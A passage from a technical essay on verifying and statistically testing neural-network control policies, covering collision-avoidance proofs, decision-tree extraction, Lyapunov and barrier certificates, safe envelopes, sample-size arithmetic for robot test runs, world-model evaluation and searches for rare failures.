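The method also depends on having few inputs. Each network reads five numbers, and the two speeds stay constant during an encounter. A system with twelve state variables and only ten grid values for each would have 10¹² cells, about 270,000 times as many as in the successful proof. Checking them at the same rate would take 16 years. A camera image as input would create far too many cells to check. If the intruder could turn, the search would have to consider every turn it might have made in each second. Sheikhi and Bak thought that verifying the original, unrounded system over its full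 operating range was beyond the tools of 2023, even with an intruder that flies straight.

Still, the case counts against the general claim that nobody can analyse learned policies in advance. The 45 networks contain 13,500 ReLUs, and no one could predict their behaviour by reading the weights. But before any aircraft flew with the policy, computer analysis found specific collisions that hundreds of millions of random tests had missed. It also proved the rounded version safe for part of the speed range. Premise 2 of the argument from opacity therefore needs to be limited by the number of inputs as well as by the size of the network.

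Engineers could also make the rounding part of the system that flies, so that the proof would apply to it directly. Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification while slightly worsening performance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a grid in a related way for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. They run a network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. Together, the network and its corrections match the original table at every grid point and take up far less memory than the table. But this guarantees only that the system gives the table's advice at those points. Engineers would still have to analyse the closed loop to find out whether that advice prevents collisions.

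## Can a policy be built so that it can be analysed?

If large networks are hard to analyse, developers could decline to deploy them and build something else. The strength of this objection depends on the alternatives. Researchers have tried replacing the network with rules that people can read, training it together with a function used to prove it safe, and proving that it stays within limits already known to be safe.

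### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether a number is above some threshold. The answers lead to a leaf, which gives the action. The two-ReLU policy is easy to write this way:

- If x is at most −2, push 1.
- Otherwise, if x is at most 2, push −0.5x.
- Otherwise, push −1.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts control networks into decision trees that behave exactly as the networks do. But an exact tree needs at least one leaf for each different linear rule in the network. With twelve inputs there can be far too many rules, and a smaller tree can only approximate the network.

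Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method for extracting small trees:

1. Run the trained network on the task and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw training examples from the record, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a decision tree on these examples.
4. Run the tree, and add the states it gets into to the record, each with the action the network would have chosen there.
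5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

Step 4 guards against the compounding errors of imitation learning by adding the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to. The weighting in step 2 keeps the tree small. VIPER measures how serious a mistake would be as the gap between the expected reward from following the network and the expected reward after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away but a lot just before it arrives. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score at Pong, whereas an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

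| Task | Nodes in tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

Only the running robot lost performance, about 4%, but its tree is hardly readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace a single decision through a deep tree, but that people can't do the tree's computations themselves. Short programs are another readable form of policy, but Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed the programs produced by an earlier method, even at balancing the pole.

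### What proofs about trees have covered

The decision tree for simplified Pong got a perfect score in 50 test runs, but Z3, a program that solves sets of logical and arithmetic conditions, found a fault in it. If the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand, found the part of the tree responsible and added a node to correct it. They then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

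They needed the game's equations for this, which they had because they designed the simplified game themselves. Without equations for the Atari version, they could only prove open-loop properties of its tree. For the cart and pole, they replaced the true equations with a linear approximation and proved safety for ten steps.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair. It trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning and uses a verifier to follow boxes of states through the closed loop. The verifier cuts each box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree chooses a single action for each piece. If a piece may leave the safe region, the program traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training runs from the regions it finds. The verifier then checks the retrained tree.

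One task is to get a car out of a valley by building up momentum. In 53 of 60 attempts, the method turned a tree that had failed verification into one proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Results were weaker for the cart and pole, where the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Even when a policy tested on this task had a near-maximal score, the verifier could not prove it safe for all 200 steps, and for one such policy it got no further than step 27. Some of these failures may be due to loose bounds, since the verifier encloses the plant's motion in boxes.

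A readable policy can still be hard to analyse in closed loop. The three-line tree above does not contain the threshold at 5, because that limit comes from the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann report that they have also encoded two-counter machines in decision trees whose questions each compare one variable with a constant. Reachability over runs of unlimited length is therefore undecidable for trees, as it is for networks. In the encoding, questions like "is p at most 3?" could identify the current line of the program, and "is c at most 0?" could test whether a counter is zero. Each leaf could then give fixed amounts for the plant to add to the line number and the counters.

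### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow runs, because it reduces a claim about the whole run to a check on single steps. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to each state x, rather like height in a bowl. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give these conditions for a plant that moves in steps:

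- V is zero at the resting point.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ above zero.

The conditions must hold throughout a set of states that no run can leave. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, and the state approaches the resting point.

For the two-ReLU policy and the plant x' = 1.2x + u, V(x) = |x| works. When |x| is at most 2, the next value of V is 0.7|x|. When |x| is between 2 and 5, the next value is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| because 0.2|x| is less than 1. If |x| starts at 4.9 or less, V falls by at least 0.4% at every step, so the run settles at zero.

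High scores don't guarantee stability either. Bastani and colleagues found that neither the network that balanced the pole perfectly nor the decision tree extracted from it was stable, because the score depended only on keeping the pole from falling. They had to extract a new tree from a classical controller, and proved it stable only for starting states in which every variable was within 0.03 of its resting value.

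A barrier function B proves that a system avoids unsafe states, whether or not it settles. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) require B to be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. A third condition keeps B from becoming negative. For continuous motion, the rate of change of B plus B itself must never be negative wherever B is at least zero, so the closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. For a plant that moves in steps, it is enough that B(x') ≥ 0 at the next state x' whenever B(x) ≥ 0. If the machine starts between −4 and 4 and crashes at 10, B(x) = 5 − |x| meets all three conditions.

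### Training a certificate with the policy

Finding V was easy with one state variable, but Paré (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, notes that there is no universal analytic method. Researchers therefore often make V a second neural network and train it along with the policy. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, found that training both from random weights often fails. They first train the policy to imitate a standard hand-designed controller, then train V for that policy, and only then train the two together. The penalty in training is

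ReLU(V(x') − V(x) + δ),

which is zero only if V falls by at least the margin δ. A search program looks for states with large penalties and adds them to the training data.

Training cannot remove every penalty. In the running example with V(x) = |x|, even the strongest push takes the machine from 6 to 6.2, so the penalty at 6 is at least 0.2 + δ whatever the policy does. To avoid this penalty, the developer has to choose a smaller region.

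Low penalties on sampled states don't prove that V falls across the whole region, so a verifier divides the region into cells. For each cell it computes an upper bound on V(x') − V(x), and a negative bound proves that V falls everywhere in the cell. If a cell fails, training resumes with the new counterexamples. Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose network designs that guarantee V is positive away from the resting point, so only the decrease needs checking. They leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, where the decrease is too small to verify. The proof can therefore show that the machine gets close to the resting point, but not that it reaches it.

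With several state variables, a run might also leave the checked region while V is still falling, and nothing is known about V's behaviour outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore compute the lowest value of V among the states outside the region that a run could reach in one step. A run that starts inside the region with V below this value can't leave, because leaving would require V to rise.

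The number of state variables soon limits the method. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained policies and Lyapunov functions for systems of increasing size, all with continuous motion:

| System | State variables | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | V falls throughout the region, except close to rest | 3 to 4 seconds |
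| Cart and pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Runs never leave one particular set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million sampled runs all settled | no proof |

In the last case, every sampled run settled, but a search still found states where V did not decrease. These findings are compatible because a policy can work even if its certificate is wrong.

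A verifier needs fewer cells when the limits in each cell are tighter. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives these tighter limits from a bound on how sharply the networks can curve. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains guaranteed certificates for plants with random disturbances and up to five state variables.

All these proofs need the plant's equations, or at least a bound on their error. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the two-ReLU system at every step. If x starts between −2 and 2, |x'| is at most 0.7|x| + 0.1, so the certificate still shows that x approaches the range from −1/3 to 1/3, but it no longer shows that x settles at zero. If nobody knows the equations, a network can learn them from data. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that proved stability for such a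 learned model and extended the proof to the real plant. But this required a bound on the model's error, which data cannot give without further assumptions.

### Repairing a policy after violations

Yu and colleagues consider the case where developers can run the plant but don't know its equations. The developers start with a trained policy and certificate and watch them in operation with one of two monitors. The simpler monitor warns when the system enters an unsafe state or when an observed state violates a condition of the certificate. It estimates the rate of change of B from two successive readings. The other monitor estimates the time left before a violation and warns when this falls below a threshold. The developers add the states that triggered warnings to the training data, retrain both networks, and repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

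Monitoring the certificate gives evidence of a problem sooner than waiting for failures. A run of the two-ReLU system that starts at 5.1 reaches 5.12 after one step, so V(x) = |x| has risen, but the run takes 22 steps to pass 10 and crash. The advantage is even clearer for stability, because no finite run can prove that a system will never settle, while a rise in V is visible immediately. A violation may also mean that only the certificate is wrong, which is one reason to retrain both the policy and the certificate.

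This procedure raised the share of safe runs on two control tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee correctness while the equations are unknown. The repair ends when the monitor stops finding violations in the runs it has checked, so it gives the developers a test result.

### Proving that a network stays inside a safe envelope

For some plants, engineers have already proved which actions are safe in which states, without settling which action is best. Such a set of permitted actions is a control envelope. For the running example, an envelope for states between −4 and 4 could permit any push that keeps the next state in that range:

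−4 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 4.

At x = 4, the inequality permits pushes from −1 to −0.8. Every state has a permitted push, so a policy that always chooses one keeps the machine between −4 and 4 for ever. A network is therefore safe if its output meets the inequality for every x in that range, which is an open-loop property that an ordinary verifier can check. The two-ReLU policy passes because it never takes the machine beyond 3.8. A policy that fails the check may still be safe. For example, a push of 0.5 at x = 3 violates the inequality but takes the machine only to 4.1, from where it can still recover.

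In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from an envelope proved safe in a logic that can describe both a program's decisions and a plant's continuous motion, and derives from it the condition that the network's outputs must meet. They proved that a network meeting this condition inherits the envelope's guarantee for runs of any length. In their cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only when the gap and relative speed meet certain conditions.

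These conditions are usually curved, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but standard verifiers accept only linear ones. A second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight pieces, divides the inputs into regions and runs a standard verifier on each region. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic takes all the inputs around it that have the same activation pattern. The network is linear for these inputs, so Mosaic can check the original curved condition exactly and discard counterexamples that exist only because of the straight pieces.

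Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after a different previous advisory. The envelope came from an earlier study of airborne collision avoidance. For intruders in level flight, they proved that two of the networks, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", are safe for an unlimited time. Unlike Bak and Tran's proof for the horizontal system, this proof did not require rounding the inputs. The other six networks each gave unsafe advice in between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of their inputs. In one case, a network switched from advising a climb to advising a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

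The two proofs don't show that the whole system is safe, because an aircraft moves between the eight networks as its advisory changes. They also leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory. A less thorough search found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The method can still reveal faults that average performance hides. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well in trials, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range, because of gusts that were unlikely to occur in a trial.

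The method works only if someone has already proved an envelope for a model of the plant. Few plants have such an envelope, and one proved for the wrong model gives no protection.

### Why camera-fed policies remain out of reach

In all these examples the policy reads a few numbers that describe the plant. The network that VIPER imitated in Atari Pong played from images, but the tree received positions and speeds already extracted from them. A tree that read the images directly would have thresholds on the brightness of single pixels, which would mean very little to a reader.

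A certificate is harder to establish for a camera-fed policy because V depends on the state while the policy's action depends on the image. Akinwande and colleagues write the image as a function of the state and of outside factors such as lighting and weather. One state can therefore produce many images, and V would have to fall for each of them. Checking cell by cell also becomes harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that when a policy reads the state, a verifier can reduce its uncertainty by splitting the widest range of states, but that the best split is no longer obvious when the policy reads pixels. An envelope has a similar problem because it sets conditions on quantities such as distance and speed, which are not among the network's inputs.

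Size is a further obstacle. Each collision-avoidance network has 270 ReLUs, while π0.5 has about 3 billion weights. A robot that folds clothes or packs boxes also handles objects whose motion is very hard to capture in equations, so there may be no adequate plant model to start from.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by separating perception from control. One network estimates the state from the image, and a small policy with a certificate or an envelope acts on the estimate. Lin and colleagues' proof for a taxiing aircraft used this split and relied on measured limits to the estimation error. This design also requires the developer to list in advance every quantity that matters. The list is short for cruise control, and the objection to deploying a policy that cannot be analysed is strong there, because a developer who chooses an opaque policy gives up a proof that was available.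 Nobody can write the list for a household robot, so refusing to deploy what cannot be analysed would at present mean doing without the robot.

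## How many test runs does it take to measure a policy's performance?

A developer who has no proof that a robot is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the measured success rate is 90%, but another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different figure. The true rate, the share of successes in an endless series of such runs, may differ from both.

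To work out how far off the measured rate might be, testers usually assume that every run succeeds with the same probability p and that no run affects another. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is then

(number of ways to choose k runs out of n) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If p were 78.2%, only 2.5% of such tests would produce 45 or more successes, and if p were 96.7%, only 2.5% would produce 45 or fewer. Values outside this range fit the result even less well, so the tester reports a range of about 78% to 97% for the true rate. Statisticians call this range the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its 95% confidence level means that ranges calculated this way will contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

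The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was one failure in 120 runs. By the same calculation, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.6%, more than five times the measured 0.8%.

More runs make the measurement more precise, but slowly. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) calculates that it takes about 100 runs to be sure of measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points. Getting within one point can take almost 10,000, because ten times the precision needs a hundred times the runs. Few robotics papers come close to even 100 runs. Of the 113 papers on robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report tests on real hardware, and 19 of those don't give the number of runs. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is ten.

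Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, propose a way to get tighter bounds on the success rate from small tests. Success counts are whole numbers, which makes the Clopper-Pearson bound more cautious than its stated confidence requires. They remove this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. After ten successes in ten runs, the usual 95% lower bound is 74%. Their bound is 79% if the random number is 0.5, and 100% if it is above 0.95. The bound is correct in exactly 95% of tests, but a regulator is unlikely to accept a bound of 100% from ten runs. Their other proposal, for runs with graded scores, is easier to defend. It bounds the whole distribution of scores, so it shows how common very bad runs could be even when the average is good.

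### What a clean record proves

Safety tests often aim for no failures at all. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is therefore probably below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

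| Runs without failure | Exact limit on failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Twenty perfect runs rule out only failure rates above 14%. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about three weeks of non-stop testing at one minute per run. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs.

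A policy that meets the required standard can easily fail a test that demands 30,000 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a better than even chance, its failure rate must be less than a quarter of the allowed rate.

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Treating each mile as a run gives

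2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need twelve and a half years to drive about 275 million miles. Covering that distance without a death would show only that the cars were no deadlier than the average driver of 2013. If one death occurred, they would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to show the same thing.

### Comparing two policies

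Developers more often need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 70%, and each policy gets n runs. The measured difference will scatter around ten points with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n) = √(0.45/n).

Testers usually accept a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, so two equally good policies will appear to differ in only 5% of tests. A real difference will be detected in 80% of tests if it is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. For a gap of ten percentage points, setting 0.1 = 2.8 × √(0.45/n) gives about 353 runs of each policy. The standard formula, which treats the two rates as equal when setting the threshold, gives 356. Halving the gap to five points roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

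Running both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. Only the pairs of runs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen assumes that this happens in 30% of pairs, because the literature does not report the figure, and finds that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap. With separate starting conditions, it can take nearly 100 runs of each policy. On the same 30% assumption, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 233 pairs. If the policies disagree more often, pairing saves fewer runs.

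### Tests that may stop early

All these calculations assume the number of runs is fixed in advance. But testers see results one at a time and are tempted to stop as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. This makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If they check ten times at even intervals, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of finding a difference between two equal policies rises to about 19%.

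Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The tester sets a maximum number of runs and a total risk, say 5%, of wrongly declaring the new policy better. Before the first run, STEP spreads this risk evenly over the possible stopping points and calculates which pairs of success counts are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each one. It makes each set of pairs as large as the risk allows.

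Two versions of a towel-folding policy had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 recorded runs each. Applied to those results, STEP would have stopped after 19 runs of each version, or after 23 if the tester had allowed for up to 500. STEP could not distinguish two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of runs, even after 100 runs of each. This is as expected, because the fixed-size formula requires about 490 runs of each to detect a gap of that size reliably.

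A second test, N-SCORE, also works with graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs,

new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results only. The tester declares the new policy better once X reaches 20.

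With pass-or-fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. The test ends after eight wins for the new policy without a loss, when X reaches 25.6, or after ten wins if it has lost once.

X behaves like a gambler's money. If the new policy is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so X does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit covers the whole series of runs, so the tester can check X after every pair and stop at any time.

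The researchers applied both tests to recorded results from a study at the Toyota Research Institute, which compared two ways of training a policy on five tasks in simulation and five on hardware. The table gives total runs for both policies. If a test could not settle a comparison, the total includes all the runs planned for it.

| Setting | Planned runs | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
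| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Stopping early cut the number of hardware runs by 25% with pass-or-fail results and 43% with graded ones, and the number of simulated runs by 36% and 70%. These reductions are relative to a plan of 50 hardware runs or 200 simulated runs per policy and task, so a study that had planned fewer runs would have saved less.

Graded scores measure how far a policy gets on average, so a policy that often nearly finishes can score higher than one that finishes more often. That may be fine for choosing between two training methods, but not for making a safety claim, unless the score reflects how dangerous each failure is.

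Ranking fifteen policies means comparing 105 pairs, and dividing a total error risk of 10% equally leaves each pair with less than 0.1%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns each settled comparison's share of the risk to those still undecided. On recorded hardware results for four policies, this took about half as many runs as equal division. With seven policies, 5,106 runs were not enough to separate the top five, whose average progress ranged from 40% to 46%. Popular ranking methods based on people's preferences produced a complete ranking from the same data, but parts of it changed as more results came in.

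### Simulators and world models as substitutes

A physics simulator, which calculates motion from equations, can run thousands of tests without wearing out a robot. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built 120 simulated tasks and used them to test policies trained only on real data. The scores correlated with those from a real-world benchmark. But on a single task, the simulated success rate can be far from the real one. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 runs on the real arm.

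A newer substitute for test runs on a real robot is the learned world model, a network trained to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy acts on a generated image, the world model generates the next one, and the cycle repeats. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies this way, and the results had a correlation of 0.989 with those from RoboArena, a project in which several institutions test policies on real robots. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

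*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.983, for six policies over 90 matched sessions. However, its world model was given each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies never had to respond to the generated images. This is a good test of whether the world model can predict where given movements lead, but weaker evidence that it could replace a real closed loop, where a wrong image can lead to a wrong action and then to a worse image.

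According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model used for evaluation should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risk profile. A high correlation between predicted and real success rates does not establish all three, because a world model that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. A policy that nearly always fails is easy to tell from one that often succeeds, and including a few such pairs can produce a high correlation. Badithela and colleagues used a world model to predict the order of six RoboArena policies whose average progress on real robots was between 35% and 46%, and the correlation was only 0.05. Their world model was different from the one in *RoboWorld*, so the narrow spread may not be the only reason for the low correlation, but developers usually have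 to choose between policies that are about this close.

Success rates estimated with world models are often too high, which is the more dangerous kind of error. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models tended to show a robot completing a task after it had missed its grasp. The line fitted to their predictions gives an apparent success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds, and 18% for one that succeeds in 10% of runs. *DreamTrue*'s own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured against a physics simulator, so the error relative to real robots remains unknown.

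Two further studies suggest that developers need to check a world model for each use. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they used only two refinement steps per prediction to save time. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two tasks with a real humanoid robot, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the task, and on whether the researchers wanted to know the kind of failure or the stage at which it occurred.

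### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A developer can measure a simulator's error instead of trusting the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. Their estimate of the real success rate is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

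Suppose 1,000 simulated runs give a success rate of 80%. In 50 of those scenes, the simulated robot succeeds 41 times (82%) and the real one 35 times (70%). The correction is −12 points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 68%. On average over many such tests, the estimate is right even if the simulator is biased, because the correction measures the bias.

Whether this saves any real runs depends on how closely the paired results agree. With plenty of simulated runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. If V is the variance of the real results and the simulated results vary just as much, the variance of the difference between them is

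2 × (1 − ρ) × V,

where ρ is the correlation within the pairs. This is smaller than V only if ρ is above 0.5. At a correlation of zero it is twice V, so the developer would have done better to ignore the simulator. Giving the simulated results less weight avoids this loss, but at zero correlation the best weight is zero and nothing is gained. If the simulated results vary less than the real ones, a lower correlation is enough. The exact condition is that the difference must vary less than the real results do.

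A test of this method used a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects, with 60 pairs per estimate and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated runs. With a correlation of 0.72 for one policy, the method saved over 25% of the hardware runs needed for an equally precise estimate. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59, and the saving was over 20%. Leaving out the hardest of this second policy's four starting positions reduced the correlation to about −0.05 and eliminated the saving, although the policy, robot and simulator were the same. The simulator had captured the difference between easy and hard positions, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

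A good simulator may also save few real runs when the hardware test is already efficient. In a towel-folding comparison in *AnyRank*, using a world model whose scores correlated at 0.89 with the real scores reduced the number of real runs from 204 to 195.

The limit is even stricter for rare failures. Suppose a certain failure never occurs in simulation or in any of the 60 real runs. By the rule of three, it could still happen in up to 5% of real runs, and a million more simulated runs would not lower that figure. Finding very rare failures and estimating how often they occur requires other methods.

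### Runs that are not independent

Real tests often break the assumptions behind these numbers. Vincent and colleagues describe a tester who keeps going until there are enough successes, and a series of runs during which the sun sets and the lighting changes. Testers can avoid both problems by writing down the number of runs and the choice of starting conditions beforehand. In the first case, they can use a sequential test instead.

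Shared circumstances are harder to remove when nobody resets the scene between jobs, as in the factory work that *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates. If jobs were independent, a robot with a 95% success rate per job would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time. But a part dropped in one job can block the next, so failures may come in clusters. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore uses the whole run, rather than the single job, as its statistical unit.

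The upper limit on a policy's failure rate depends on how many of the test results are independent. If fifty runs of ten jobs each all succeed, and every job counts as an independent result, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.6%. If the jobs in a run always succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent results, and the limit rises to 6%. Results from a fleet of cars are not fully independent either, because all the cars run the same software and many may drive the same streets in the same weather.

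Choosing the best of several policies by their test results also tends to inflate the chosen policy's measured success rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a policy, 50 runs each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The best one will typically succeed in about 45 of its 50 runs, or 90%. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new runs.

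### Conditions that differ from use

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample of runs, but it applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew them. By the rule of three, the tester's million passing runs of the two-ReLU system would put its failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for starts between −2 and 2.

The same thing happens with less obvious changes. In the 2025 study by Snyder and colleagues, a policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of runs with one combination of towel and mug and 28% with the other.

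Even if the tests cover every condition, they may not cover them in the proportions the robot will meet in use. A delivery robot that fails in 1% of daytime runs and 20% of night runs will fail in about 2.9% of tests if a tenth of them take place at night. If half of its real work is at night, it will fail in about 10.5% of runs. A developer who knows the real mix of conditions can reweight the results, but then needs enough runs in each condition to measure its failure rate separately. For a household robot, nobody knows the real mix. Data from use can improve the estimate, but only after the developer has decided to deploy the robot.

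### A new policy restarts the count

Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) state in *Physical AI* that new weights need validation before release. In the small network, changing one weight to 0.9 makes runs from −4 fail, so a clean record under the old weight from starts between −4.5 and 4.5 would have been misleading about the changed network.

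An engineer could calculate which test results still hold after a change to a simple controller, but no such calculation is available for a large network, so strictly speaking, testing has to start again. A company that updates its driving policy every month would then have to drive each version 275 million miles without a death within a month. Comparing the old and new versions on the same scenes takes far fewer runs and can catch a large drop in performance. But if the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 runs to two in 10,000, a few hundred paired runs will almost certainly show no difference.

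A developer who tests in a simulator still needs new real runs for each version of the policy, to measure how much to correct the simulated results. Badithela and colleagues (2025) note that the gap between simulated and real results can vary with the policy, even on the same robot and in the same simulator.

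## How can testers find rare failures before deployment?

A failure that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear in a hundred thousand random tests. Testers can improve their chances of finding it by choosing the conditions of each run instead of drawing them at random. In simulation, they control everything that disturbs the machine, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other cars. A program can then search for combinations of these disturbances that make the policy fail.

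Write d = (d₁, d₂, …) for the disturbances at each step, f(d) for the resulting run, p(d) for how probable these disturbances are in real use, and ψ for the set of runs that meet the specification. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Falsification: find any failure | find d such that f(d) ∉ ψ |
| Find the most likely failure | maximise p(d) subject to f(d) ∉ ψ |
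| Estimate the probability of failure | P = E[1{f(d) ∉ ψ}], with d drawn from p |

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so its average, written E, is the share of runs that fail.

The two-ReLU system shows how the tasks differ. Suppose a random disturbance acts at every step, so that x' = 1.2x + u + d, where d is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The machine starts at 4, and a run fails if x is 5 or more after three steps. A single push of 1.2 at the first step takes x to 5, where it stays without further disturbance. Three smaller pushes of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.38 take it to 4.36, 4.69 and 5.01. Either sequence is enough for falsification. But the single push is six standard deviations, and the three smaller pushes together are about 15,000 times as likely, which makes them close to the most likely failure. The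 total probability of failure is about 1 in 42,000.

### Searching with a score

A search for rare failures works better if it scores how close each run came to violating its specification, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success. Engineers can write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and use it to compute a score called robustness for each run. Robustness is positive if the run met the specification and negative if it did not, and its size gives the margin.

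For the earlier rule on aircraft separation (at least 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically), the robustness at each moment is the larger of

horizontal distance − 500 and vertical distance − 100,

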